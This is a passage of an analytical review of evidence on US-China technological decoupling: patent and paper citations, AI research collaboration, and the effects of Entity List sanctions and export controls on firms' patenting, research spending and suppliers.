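Yang and colleagues also found that fields were more likely to be in the falling group if their American patents cited more basic science, if they accounted for more of all American patents, or if China was closer to catching up. They measured how close China was by the American share of the citations that the two countries' patents received from abroad. That share averaged 97.5%, so American patents often dominated even in the fields where China was closer.

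They use this pattern to infer how the United States chooses its targets. But the falling group is defined by companies' filing decisions, not by government lists. In fields where Chinese rivals were catching up, American companies may have filed less in China because they expected to lose sales there, with or without a policy.

### American and Chinese patents inside China

*Sino-US Tech Decoupling* (Cai, Chen and Ma, 2022) compares the technologies that American and Chinese applicants tried to patent in China. Its index of technological proximity is high when both groups file in similar fields, which the researchers interpret as strong competition. The index was high and stable from 2010, then fell steadily after the United States began its technology restrictions. The paper identifies six fields, including computer technology and digital communication, in which American applicants changed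 their filing strategy after 2018.

This is closer to AI than the industries Yang and colleagues emphasise, but it instead measures how much the two groups' patenting overlaps across fields. A simple version of such an index adds up the smaller of the two groups' shares in each field. If both groups file half their applications in computing and half in chemistry, the overlap is 100%. If Chinese applicants then move to 70% computing and 30% chemistry, the overlap drops to 80%, even though the American shares have not changed. Chinese patenting was growing quickly in these years, so a fall in proximity could come from the Chinese side.

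Less overlap also doesn't necessarily mean less learning. Two companies can work on different parts of the same system and still read each other's patents closely. The data after 2018 also cover a short period and are incomplete, because Cai and colleagues submitted their article in December 2020, when most applications filed after mid-2019 were still secret.

### Families in generative AI

WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) provides more recent evidence on AI, covering systems that produce text, images, code and similar output. WIPO counts a patent family as international if applications have been published in at least two jurisdictions, and treats foreign filing as a sign that the applicant hopes to sell the invention. International families rose from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025, by year of first publication, but their share of all generative AI families fell from about 14%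 to 9%.

Here too, the share fell mostly because the total grew, from about 14,000 families to 37,808. Most of these families came from China, where applicants usually file only at home. Many of the newest families are also incomplete, because their owners still have time to apply abroad. The number of families filed abroad grew, which is good evidence against a general retreat from foreign patenting in generative AI.

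WIPO counts a patent family with German and French members the same way as one with American and Chinese members, so its count is not evidence about the United States and China in particular. Fang and colleagues found closer citation ties in AI patents granted up to 2023, but those ties don't show whether fewer inventions are being patented in both countries. An American company can stop filing in China while Chinese patents continue to cite the patents it files in the United States.

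## Do Chinese scientists draw less on American research?

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports that after 2016, Chinese papers in science and engineering cited American work about 6.5% less, relative to British work. The decline began well before the main AI export controls, and the growth of Chinese science may explain some or all of it. Studies of AI alone mostly look at papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers. The number of these papers grew until at least 2021, but by less than would be expected from the two countries' other research ties.

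### How paper citations differ from patent citations

New AI methods often appear in papers first. A laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train a language model can post a paper within weeks, and it may never apply for a patent. If a team in Hangzhou improves the method, it can publish a paper citing the original a few months later. A patent application on the same improvement would usually still be secret then.

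Researchers choose most of their papers' references themselves, although reviewers sometimes ask for more. Unlike patents, papers have no examiner who adds citations, and there is no legal penalty for leaving one out. Citations between papers are therefore closer than patent citations to a record of what the researchers knew.

But authors may cite a colleague because that person will judge their next grant application, or avoid citing a source because it could cause them political trouble.

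### American and British papers in Chinese reference lists

Flynn and colleagues studied 2.1 million papers that teams based in mainland China published between 2011 and 2019, in fields from engineering to medicine. They calculated the shares of each paper's references that went to American and to British work, then compared how the two shares changed from 2016. Other economists had developed the method to study how the First World War disrupted science. Britain is a reasonable comparison because its scientists work in a similar mix of fields and it attracts many Chinese students.

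The figures in the May 2025 revision imply that American papers received about 21% of the references on average and British papers about 4%. From 2016, the American share fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share. Flynn and colleagues also describe this as an 11% decline, but they calculate that by dividing by the average of the American and British shares. Dividing by the American share alone gives 6.5%.

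| References counted | Fall in the American share relative to the British | Fall as a percentage of the average American share |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.4 points | 6.5% |
| Papers from the previous five years | 1.4 points | 10% |
| The most cited 1% in each field | 1.4 points | about 4% |
| The most cited 1%, previous five years | 3.2 points | about 12% |

The last two percentages are calculated from the published coefficients and averages. Flynn and colleagues argue that Chinese scientists lost knowledge rather than just changing their citing habits, because the fall was concentrated in citations to recent and leading work. The table shows this concentration only for recent work. Citations to leading American papers of all ages fell proportionally less than citations to American papers in general.

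Flynn and colleagues also tested whether American scientists cite Chinese research less, by comparing American papers with British ones. On average, 1.7% of the references in these papers were to Chinese work. The study found no detectable change in American papers relative to British ones, but a fall of up to about 0.15 percentage points, or 9% of the average, is within its margin of error. American scientists may therefore have cut their citations of Chinese work by the same proportion as Chinese scientists cut their citations of American work.

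American citations of Chinese work were already low. In chemistry, Chinese articles received only half as many American citations as articles from other countries, according to the raw data in Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*

### Is there simply more and better Chinese work to cite?

China's share of articles in leading computer science journals rose from 2.4% in 2000 to 42.5% in 2021, according to *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025). KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common author affiliation on papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, followed by Google. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) finds that Chinese AI papers have also received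 more citations on average than American ones since about 2019, but warns that this does not establish higher quality, because citations also depend on the size and citation habits of a country's research community.

Chinese scientists have less need to cite foreign research when more good work is available at home. Flynn and colleagues expect the comparison with Britain to remove this effect, because citations to British papers should fall too. But the comparison removes it only if the American and British shares fall by the same number of percentage points, which is unlikely when one is about five times as large as the other.

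Suppose Chinese papers give 22% of their references to American work and 4% to British work, and references to new Chinese research then replace 7.6% of each. The American share falls by 1.7 percentage points and the British share by 0.3. The 1.4-point difference matches the published estimate, even though Chinese scientists have not turned away from the United States in particular.

The timing is evidence against this explanation. The two shares moved in parallel before 2016 and then diverged abruptly, but Chinese science had already been growing for years. Growth alone could explain the break only if Chinese work began replacing foreign work faster at about that time. Comparing percentage changes in the two shares would be a better test, but the main estimates use percentage points.

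Qiu and colleagues tested more directly whether the amount and quality of Chinese work explain how much of its recognition comes from home. They used articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021, and defined home bias as

home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of world publications

Home bias is the share of a country's citations that come from home minus its share of publications. China's was 42.3 points (57.2% minus about 14.9%), and the American figure was 15.9 points (37.1% minus 21.2%). Subtracting the publication share adjusts for the number of Chinese scientists who could cite Chinese work. Better papers should not raise the measure either, because they should attract more citations from everywhere.

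Qiu and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for each country's strengths in every field and period. China's home bias was still 29 points higher than the average country's. In countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to concern the same topic as the cited article, which suggests that some home citations are favours or formalities.

More and better Chinese research therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern. Recent political tensions don't either, because China's home bias was already 28.5 points for articles published in 2000 and has risen steadily since. The measure also counts citations received, so it can be high because foreigners overlook Chinese work, as the chemistry data suggest.

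Even with this home bias, Chinese scientists cite American research far more readily than American scientists cite Chinese research. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang et al., 2026) found this in 39 million papers from 2000 to 2022, after adjusting for distance and for how much each city publishes.

### Students, careers and a chilling effect

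Flynn and colleagues also studied the movement of scientists, using CVs researchers posted online and inferring ethnicity from names. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely than before to enter an American doctoral programme, relative to other students. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Those who did graduate in the United States were 4% less likely to take their first job there.

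Chinese scientists cited American research less, but with no clear loss of output, at least by 2019. Those who had relied heavily on American research published about as much as similar scientists in China who had relied on British research. In the United States, however, ethnically Chinese researchers published 8 to 11% less than comparable colleagues and were 10% more likely to stop publishing.

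Flynn and colleagues attribute much of this to a chilling effect, in which people withdraw because they expect hostility, even if no rule excludes them. The declines began in 2016, two years before the Justice Department started its anti-espionage programme, the China Initiative, and the government set new visa limits for Chinese students. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States with no Chinese co-authors, grants or previous addresses lost about as much output as those with such ties. The fall in doctoral enrolment was almost entirely at universities in Republican-leaning states.

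Citations may also reflect this fear. American teams with at least one ethnically Chinese author reduced the share of their references going to Chinese papers by 0.65 percentage points relative to similar British teams, or about a quarter of the average share. These authors may have read as much Chinese work as before but become more cautious about citing it.

This evidence is strongest for people who live in the United States or are considering a move there, and weaker for a scientist in Wuhan, who risks little by citing an American paper. She may cite American work less because fewer colleagues return from American laboratories with new ideas, but Flynn and colleagues do not trace that link. The timing also raises doubts, because many papers published in 2016 were finished before that year's presidential campaign peaked.

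The decline began about three years before the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List and more than six years before the October 2022 chip rules. Any estimate of the controls' effect therefore has to account for that earlier trend, whatever caused it, as with foreign citations of American patents. If the chilling effect is real, a new control might also discourage scientists whose work it does not cover, and citations alone could not distinguish that response from the effect of losing access to a chip or a machine.

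### Joint papers and cross-citation in AI

Flynn and colleagues do not report AI separately. The main study of American and Chinese AI scientists is *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024). It covers 5.4 million AI papers and about 363,000 scientists from 2000 to 2021. The two countries produced fewer than 1,000 joint AI papers a year before 2010. The number then grew but remained a small fraction of either country's output.

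People who move between the countries are responsible for many of these ties. The United States was the largest source of AI scientists moving to China, and China was the largest source of those moving to the United States. AlShebli and colleagues matched these migrants with scientists of similar career age, output and citations who had not made the move:

| AI scientists | Later papers with co-authors in the other country |
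|---|---|
| Moved from the United States to China | 54% |
| Similar scientists in China who had not | 2.8% |
| Moved from China to the United States | 42% |
| Similar scientists in the United States who had not | 1.5% |

For those who moved to China, the share fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% a decade later. If fewer Chinese students train in America, joint AI research could therefore be lower for many years.

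Joint papers also received more citations than papers from the same year and institution, with the same team size, that had no partner from the other country. For papers led from the United States, this advantage appeared only in the last five years of the data. It persisted when AlShebli and colleagues left out citations from the lead author's own country. Collaboration may improve the research, but scientists with promising projects may also find foreign partners more easily.

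Counts of joint papers don't show whether the two countries work together as much as one would expect from their size. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) addressed this in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, using about 2 million AI papers published up to 2021. They built a random network in which each country kept, on average, its total number of links and partners. They then expressed the gap between the real and random networks as

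z = (observed links − expected links) / standard deviation

From 2000 to 2021, joint papers and citations between the United States and China increased in number but fell further below the expected level. The divergence therefore began long before the current controls.

A z-score can fall just because paper counts grow. If the model predicts 100 joint papers with a standard deviation of 10, and the countries write 80, z is −2. If it predicts 1,000 with a standard deviation of 32, and they write 800, z is about −6, although the shortfall is 20% both times. Gallo and colleagues found an even stronger divergence after correcting for the variance in their model, which makes this less of a concern. They also combined citations in both directions, so we can't tell from their result whether Chinese scientists drew less on American work.

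Gallo and colleagues' finding can be true even though Fang and colleagues found that American and Chinese AI patents increasingly cite each other, because the two studies made different comparisons. Fang and colleagues compared foreign citations with domestic ones, whereas Gallo and colleagues compared the link between the two countries with what each country's total links would predict. Trends may also differ between papers and patents.

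More recent but less complete evidence suggests that collaboration has weakened. Joint AI papers increased about fourfold between 2010 and 2021 but by only 2.1% in 2021, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). That paper finds that the share of machine learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the fall to less work between China and the United States. It attributes this to political tension, but the pandemic also disrupted travel in those years.

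As with patent families, the share can fall while the number grows. Across all fields, about 110,000 Chinese papers had foreign co-authors in 2018, or 26.6% of the total. By 2023 the share had dropped by 7.2%, mainly because Chinese scientists worked less with Americans, according to Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* (2024). Even if the drop was 7.2 percentage points, rather than 7.2% of the earlier share, the number of papers with foreign co-authors would still have risen to about 147,000, because China's total output had almost doubled.

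The same caution applies to computing. The innovation researcher Marina Zhang told The Wire China that the share of joint American and Chinese publications has been declining (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026). Meanwhile, the share of Association for Computing Machinery articles by authors based in China rose from 20% in 2020 to 40% in 2025.

### From American research to patents

Patents also cite scientific papers, which connects research to inventions. In *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, Esposito (2026) used these citations to simulate barriers to knowledge at the American border. He began with papers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, and followed citations from paper to paper until they reached a US patent.

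Suppose NSF funds a paper in Pittsburgh on sparse neural networks. A team in Zurich cites it, a team in Hangzhou cites the Zurich paper, and the Austin company cites the Hangzhou paper in a patent. This path has three steps, the median in Esposito's data. It crosses the American border twice, on the way to Zurich and on the way back to Austin.

Esposito found such paths for 360,419 NSF-funded papers. American scientists wrote 83% of the papers at the start, and American inventors produced 62% of the patents at the end. But foreign scientists wrote 56% of the papers in between.

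He then randomly deleted citations that crossed the American border, in steps from 10% to 100%. If he deletes half, the Pittsburgh path has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of surviving. When a path breaks, the program searches for the next shortest route from the original paper to any patent.

Deleting half of the cross-border citations reduced the number of paths ending in American inventors' patents by 11% and the number ending in foreign inventors' patents by 7%. Deleting all of them reduced the numbers by 16% and 64%, respectively. With complete isolation, American "innovation productivity" fell by 50% overall and by more than that in AI.

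Much of that last result comes from how Esposito defines productivity, which is the number of paths that end in American patents divided by the number of American papers in the middle of those paths. With complete isolation, American scientists would have to write all of those middle papers, compared with 54.7% in the real data. That alone would reduce the measure by about 45%.

Esposito takes the paths from real citations but assumes the effects of the barriers. In the simulation, a barrier randomly removes citations between the United States and every other country, so a British paper is as likely to disappear as a Chinese one. Nobody repeats the lost research at home or writes a new paper to fill the gap. Export controls, by contrast, target particular items and users and leave published papers free to read.

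The measured declines are also much smaller than most of the simulated ones. Flynn and colleagues estimated a 6.5% fall in citations of American work, in Chinese papers only. Esposito's mildest scenario deletes 10% of citations between the United States and the rest of the world, and it slightly increases the number of paths that end in American patents.

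## What happens to a Chinese firm's patenting once it is on the US Entity List?

Studies disagree on whether Chinese firms patent less or more after the Commerce Department puts them on the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, found that patent applications fell by 10 to 24%, depending on the method. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025), which covers manufacturers on China's stock exchanges, found a rise of about 28%. The two studies use different firms, years and comparison groups, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

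Most of this research measures inventive output, such as patents or research spending, and does not show whether knowledge flows fell. Cao and colleagues come closest to measuring these flows because they also count the American inventors named on Chinese firms' patents.

### A fall in patents after listing

Cao and colleagues searched PATSTAT, a worldwide patent database, for the Chinese names on the Entity List from 1997 to 2021. Their sample contains about 28,000 Chinese firms that had applied for patents in at least three years since 2006. They found 182 firms that were on the list or belonged to a group with a member on it. Their main estimates use only firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019.

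Before 2018, the firms on the list averaged 81 applications a year and the others only 14, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Cao and colleagues therefore paired each listed firm with an unlisted one from the same sector and with a similar patent record. They then reweighted the comparison firms so that their average record equalled that of the listed firms, and estimated

ln(1 + applications) = β × (on the list by this year) + controls + firm effects + sector-year effects + error

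The firm effects remove permanent differences between firms, and the sector-year effects remove anything that affects a whole sector in a given year. The estimate of β was −0.104, which converts to a fall of 9.9%.

When Cao and colleagues weighted patents by the citations they received within three years, relative to similar patents, the fall was 14.0%. This is only weak evidence that the average patent became less valuable, because the weighted and unweighted coefficients differ by 0.047 and the weighted one has a standard error of 0.05. The database also dates from spring 2022, so patents published after spring 2019 had not had three years to collect citations.

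A regression like this can mislead when firms join the list in different years, because it partly uses firms already on the list as the comparison for later ones. Suppose one firm joined in 2015 and is still losing 8% of its patents a year in 2018, when a second firm joins and loses 10%. Comparing the two gives an effect of only 2%. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which compares newly listed firms only with firms not on the list. They found a fall of 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 38%.

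The paper still treats the 9.9% as its main result, arguing that the bias is small because fewer than 1% of firms are on the list. But that share is for the full sample, and the regression uses a much smaller set of matched firms, in which listed firms must make up a far larger share. The main regression also controls for each firm's patent stock in the previous year. A listing that reduces patenting also reduces that stock, so the control removes part of the effect. For both reasons, 24% is probably the better estimate.

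The reported fall in a third model, which uses counts instead of logarithms, is 21%, but that figure includes a difference between the two groups that existed before the listing. The coefficient for the listing alone, −0.365, implies a fall of 31%.

### Huawei and the later listings

These estimates probably leave out Huawei, the best-known firm on the list. Before matching, listed firms averaged 81 applications a year, with a standard deviation of 501. In the matched sample, the average was 31 and the standard deviation was 63. Matching therefore seems to have removed the largest patentees, presumably because no unlisted firm resembled them. Studies of publicly traded companies also leave out Huawei because it is privately held.

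The estimates also cover very little time after the listings that matter most for AI. Because applications stay secret for 18 months, a database from spring 2022 contains few filed after autumn 2020. That leaves about 16 months of reasonably complete data after the May 2019 listings. Cao and colleagues discard applications from after 2019 when they calculate patent stocks. If they do the same for the patent counts, only about seven months remain.

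In the year-by-year results, the fall becomes clear only from the second year after a listing, so it must come mostly from firms listed in 2018 or earlier. Most Chinese organisations were added later. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, counted at most 25 Chinese additions in any year before 2018, but 204 in 2020 and 308 in 2024.

It is also hard to decide which firms the controls affected. Cao and colleagues count a whole corporate group as sanctioned when one member is listed. For example, they count firms across the China Electronics Technology Group as sanctioned because its 54th Research Institute was listed. The restrictions did not automatically apply to separate affiliates in those years, so some of the "sanctioned" firms could still buy American goods without the extra licences. This probably makes the estimated effect too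 small.

### Fewer American co-inventors

Cao and colleagues measured collaboration by inventors' countries of residence. After a listing, the probability that a firm worked with a US-based inventor in a year when it patented fell by 4.7 percentage points relative to the comparison firms. For inventors based in Europe, Canada and Australia, it fell by 5.7 points.

They conclude that Chinese firms are turning to advanced Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea instead. Their estimates for listed firms do not support this. The number of Asian inventors per patent rose by 0.012, with a standard error of 0.052, and the probability of having any Asian co-inventor fell slightly. Unlisted firms in the same technology fields had a detectable rise of 0.030 Asian inventors per patent.

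Collaboration with Americans was also declining before most of the listings. Between 2002 and 2012, American inventors contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese firms obtained in Europe, the United States and the international system. That share has fallen since 2012.

These data have two weaknesses as a measure of collaboration. The first is that an American co-inventor may work for the Chinese firm. Between 2006 and 2020, 13.7% of the Chinese firms' patents named a foreign inventor, but only 4.6% had a foreign company as co-applicant. Some of the foreign inventors on patents without a foreign co-applicant probably worked in the firms' own laboratories abroad, so a fall in co-invention could mean that a firm closed its laboratory in the US.

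The second weakness is that many inventors' addresses are missing. Cao and colleagues had to infer the country of nearly half the inventors from the office where each inventor first filed. If a firm responds to its listing by filing only in China, an American engineer on its patents may then count as Chinese. This could happen often enough to matter, because in their main regression listed firms also filed about 16% fewer applications abroad.

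### Firms with and without American partners

The effect on patenting differed greatly between firms that had previously worked with American inventors and firms that had not. The table shows the published coefficients converted into percentages.

| Years included | Firms without earlier American co-inventors | Firms with earlier American co-inventors |
|---|---|---|
| All years | +56% | −19% |
| Only years with at least one application | +10%, not distinguishable from zero | −16% |

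The whole decline therefore comes from firms with American ties. Firms without such ties applied for patents in more years than before, but it is unclear whether they applied for more patents in each of those years.

This pattern fits the idea that listing hurts a firm by cutting it off from American colleagues. But the regression does not control for trends common to all firms with American partners. If political tension was hurting all such firms, listed or not, the estimated effect of listing would include part of that loss. Firms with American partners may have depended more on American chips and software, so losing those products could also explain the decline.

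Stronger domestic research protected some firms. Patent applications fell by 15% at most listed firms but hardly changed at those whose patent stocks were in the top tenth of their industries. Sectors nearer the technological frontier also did better. Cao and colleagues measured nearness to the frontier by China's share of the inventions that Chinese and American firms patented in Europe, the United States and Japan together. Their model implies that patenting falls by about 16% at the average share of 15%, and does not fall at a share of 20%.

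### More applications from publicly traded manufacturers

*Trading Quality for Quantity?* follows 2,891 Chinese manufacturers from 2015 to 2023. It counts a company as sanctioned if the company itself, its parent or a subsidiary was on the Entity List. After the Commerce Department listed the state aircraft maker AVIC in December 2020, for example, 14 of its publicly traded affiliates were counted as sanctioned. The patent data run to June 2025, by which time even applications from late 2023 were public.

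Sanctioned companies increased their applications for invention patents in China by about 28% relative to other manufacturers, but the share of applications granted within 18 months fell by 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points (the average across all companies was about 9%). If a company with 100 applications, 9 of them granted within 18 months, followed this pattern, it would file 128 applications and have about 7 granted in that time.

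The paper uses quick grants as an early sign of quality because citations take years to accumulate. A good application may pass examination quickly, but speed also depends on whether the applicant requests faster treatment and whether the government prioritises the field. The decline occurred mainly in state-owned companies and in fields that Chinese industrial policy did not favour, so it may partly reflect those priorities. A company under American scrutiny may also want to avoid a quick grant because it makes the invention public sooner.

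The share of applications granted by the end of the data fell by about 8 percentage points. This is somewhat better evidence of lower quality, although some of the applications not yet granted may still have been pending.

Patent applications began to rise in the year of the listing. New research rarely leads to an application that fast, so the first increase probably came from companies deciding to patent work they had already done. They may have wanted to protect it, to satisfy officials or to qualify for support. The rise lasted at least three years, long enough for new research to have contributed later.

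In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a draft they call very preliminary, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) also found more patents among publicly traded companies on the list. But their main patent regressions compare companies within the same industry without adjusting for each company's usual level of patenting. Companies on the list averaged 10.3 invention patent applications a year, against 4.8 for the others. Some of the estimated rise may therefore reflect BIS's choice of companies that already patented more.

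### Research spending and company size

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no detectable change in companies' research spending in the year they were added to the Entity List, though total assets fell by about 6% and government subsidies rose by about 23%. They studied publicly traded manufacturers and information technology companies from 2015 to 2022 and matched each newly listed company with a similar unlisted one.

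This result helps explain why other studies had found that research intensity rose. According to Hayakawa and Yang, some of these studies measure research intensity by dividing research spending by total assets. If a company with assets of 1 billion yuan spends 60 million on research, its research intensity is 6%. If its assets then fall by 6%, its intensity rises to 6.4% without any extra research spending. However, the fall in assets disappeared when Hayakawa and Yang used the Callaway and Sant'Anna method.

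Liu and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that companies on the Entity List raised research spending by 195 to 248 million yuan a year. They measured the change in yuan, whereas Hayakawa and Yang used logarithms, which measure proportional change. The listed companies averaged 684 million yuan of research spending and the others 199 million. If both groups had increased their spending by 30%, the listed companies would have added 205 million and the others 60 million. Measured in yuan, the 145 million difference would look like an effect of the Entity List.

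Hayakawa and Yang also found that companies built up inventories if BIS reviewed their suppliers' licence applications case by case, while those whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial received more subsidies. Inventories and subsidies could both keep research going for a time. The estimates stop one year after listing, so they cannot show what happened when the inventories ran out.

Albertson and colleagues followed firms for longer and found much greater damage to their business. Their financial data covered 2012 to 2024 for 149 firms on the Entity List, some of them privately owned. Revenue fell by an average of 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, and the losses in revenue and employment grew over five years. Measures of solvency did not detectably change, but the sample includes only firms with at least three years of data after listing, so it would exclude many firms that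 failed.

### Firms upstream and downstream

Besides measuring decoupling, Han and colleagues used data on publicly traded companies up to 2021 to examine how the effects of sanctions spread through a network of technologies. In this network, a field is upstream if sanctioned fields cite its patents and downstream if it cites theirs. For example, if BIS sanctions firms that design memory chips, a materials field whose patents they cite is upstream, and a server field that cites their patents is downstream.

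Research has found that sanctioned firms and firms downstream became less profitable and less inventive, while upstream firms became more productive and produced more original inventions. One explanation is that sanctioned firms lost American sources and turned to Chinese ones, which gave upstream firms more reason to invent.

Cao and colleagues adapted the method and found effects on patent counts in the same directions. A one-standard-deviation increase in a field's downstream exposure to sanctions was associated with about 1.7% fewer applications, and the same increase in upstream exposure with about 1.9% more. These effects are small compared with the losses at the listed firms themselves.

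Liu and colleagues looked at suppliers instead of citation links, and found that patenting fell among the direct Chinese suppliers of listed firms but rose among other companies in the suppliers' industries. This does not necessarily contradict Han and colleagues' findings, because a company can sell machine parts to Huawei even if Huawei's patents don't cite that company's inventions.

### Why the results differ

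| Study | Firms studied | Years | Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Patenting firms, listed 2013 to 2019 | 2006 to about 2020 | Applications in any country | −10% or −24% |
| | | | Applications weighted by citations | −14% |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Publicly traded manufacturers | 2015 to 2023 | Invention applications in China | +28% |
| | | | Share granted within 18 months | −3.6 to −3.9 points |
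| Liu and colleagues | Publicly traded companies | Up to 2023 | Patent applications | Rise |
| | | | Research spending | +195 to 248 million yuan |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturers and IT companies | 2015 to 2022 | Research spending | No detectable change |
| Han and colleagues | Publicly traded companies | 2000 to 2021 | Inventive output and profitability | Fall |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 public and private firms | 2012 to 2024 | Revenue | −58% |

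Neither the place of filing nor the use of logarithms explains why some studies find more patents and others fewer. Cao and colleagues count each invention once, wherever the firm first filed it, and listed firms filed nearly all their inventions in China, so a drop in foreign filings alone could not have produced the fall they found. When both studies used patent counts instead of logarithms, Cao and colleagues' estimate still implied a fall of about 31%, while *Trading Quality for Quantity?* still found a rise of about 40%.

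The type of firm probably matters more. Publicly traded companies can raise money from investors, and many receive state support. They may resemble the strong patentees in Cao and colleagues' sample, whose applications hardly changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues also studied publicly traded companies and found less inventive output.

Earlier ties to American inventors could explain why the results differ. In Cao and colleagues' sample, patenting rose among firms without American partners. If few of the publicly traded manufacturers had such partners, their patenting would probably rise too. Researchers could test this by comparing publicly traded companies that had American partners with those that did not.

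The choice of comparison group may also matter. Cao and colleagues compare firms within the same sector and year. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* adjusts for changes common to all manufacturers but not for those in a single industry. Many of its sanctioned companies make computers and communications equipment. If patenting in that industry accelerated after 2018 because of Chinese industrial policy, the study's estimate of the Entity List's effect would include some of that increase. The sanctioned companies' patenting was not already growing faster than other companies' before the listings, which is evidence against a long-running industry trend but not against a new one.

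The two studies also overlap only for firms listed in 2018 and 2019. Firms listed later had more warning and could expect more support. However, *Trading Quality for Quantity?* still found a rise of about 24% after excluding the years after 2021, so its result does not depend on the most recent data.

The studies therefore do disagree about patent counts, although both results could be right for different firms. They disagree less about research than it seems, because the ratio of research spending to assets can rise while spending stays the same. It is less clear whether listed firms shrink. Hayakawa and Yang found no detectable change in total income, while Albertson and colleagues found that revenue fell by more than half. Privately owned firms and a longer period after listing may explain some of the difference.

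### Losses for American suppliers

American companies also lose customers because of export controls, and with them some of the money that pays for research. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, identified 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had added to the Entity List or to one of two related lists. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than expected from market movements, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also declined, while their investment in buildings and equipment did not detectably change.

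The losses in the company accounts may be slightly too large for a typical supplier, because Crosignani and colleagues excluded 17 cases from that part of the study. In those cases, the supplier's most negative share-price reaction did not come from the first listing of a customer. They report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

Suppliers also withdrew from Chinese customers that were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75% more of these relationships than similar exporters did, and formed 60 to 68% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared future listings or illegal resale to a listed firm. An unlisted Chinese factory may therefore also lose the knowledge it got from visiting engineers. Unlisted firms are an imperfect comparison group because they are affected too.

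Evidence on American patenting is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that the patents of affected American suppliers became less valuable, measured by how share prices moved over the three days starting with the grant date, and received fewer citations. The citation result is less certain because their data end in 2023, which left the newest patents little time to be cited.

Cao and colleagues found no overall change in patenting by American firms in the fields that the sanctions affected most. But firms that had worked with Chinese inventors filed about 5% fewer applications, while firms without such ties filed about 23% more. As with the Chinese firms, the model does not separate the effect of the sanctions from a general decline among companies with partners in the other country.

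### Gains for suppliers elsewhere

Chinese firms on the lists replaced some American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from existing suppliers in other countries. Crosignani and colleagues found that revenue rose at non-American companies that supplied the sanctioned firms and were not subject to the controls. They give the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, which increased its sales to sanctioned Chinese firms before the Dutch government restricted its exports.

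ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, estimated the effects of the American chip industry losing the Chinese market completely. In its model, American companies cut semiconductor research spending by about 24%, or $14 billion. South Korean companies gain about $21 billion in sales, companies in the European Union $15 billion and Taiwanese companies $14 billion. The projection assumes a much more complete break than the current controls, which still let American companies apply for licences to sell some AI chips to China.

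## What do earlier export controls and wartime breaks show?

Chinese companies that lost access to American goods under a 2007 export control later patented more. Scientists published less when the First World War cut them off from foreign research. In East Germany during the Cold War, stolen technology raised productivity while the country's own research suffered. Someone relying on citations and patent counts would miss or misread much of this.

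Older cases are easier to study than the recent controls because some of the breaks were much sharper, the aftermath lasted for years, and the patent records are complete. The main study of the 2007 rule follows companies for six and a half years after it took effect. An equally long study of the October 2022 chip rules won't be possible until about October 2030, when the last applications will have been published.

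### The 2007 China rule

In June 2007 BIS began to require a licence for certain goods that exporters could previously send to China without one. The requirement applied if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. The draft rule of July 2006 had covered 77 customs product codes. After public comments and a review, BIS dropped 18 of them and kept 59.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the dropped goods to build a comparison group. (They are a different team from Liu, Ruan and Zheng, who studied the suppliers of companies on the Entity List.) They counted a Chinese manufacturer as affected if it had imported any of the controlled goods before 2007. The comparison companies had imported at least one of the dropped goods and none of the controlled ones. The data cover about 10,400 importers between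 2000 and 2013, and the model is a difference-in-differences regression:

outcome = β × (affected company) × (2007 or later) + company effects + county-year effects + earlier characteristics × year effects + error

| Outcome | Companies with any in a year, before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the US | 27% | −18.2 points | −89.5% |
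| Controlled goods imported from any country | 53% | −10.1 points | −55.4% |
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
| Applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
| Other applications | 12% | +2.9 points | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on applications | 14% | +2.3 points | +30.4% |

Affected companies did not fully replace the American goods with goods from elsewhere. They patented more in technologies both related and unrelated to the controlled goods, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a broad effort to adapt.

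### How large were the effects?

The percentages for research spending are less exact than they look. Most companies reported no research spending, and the logarithm of zero does not exist, so Liu and colleagues used a similar function that does allow zeros:

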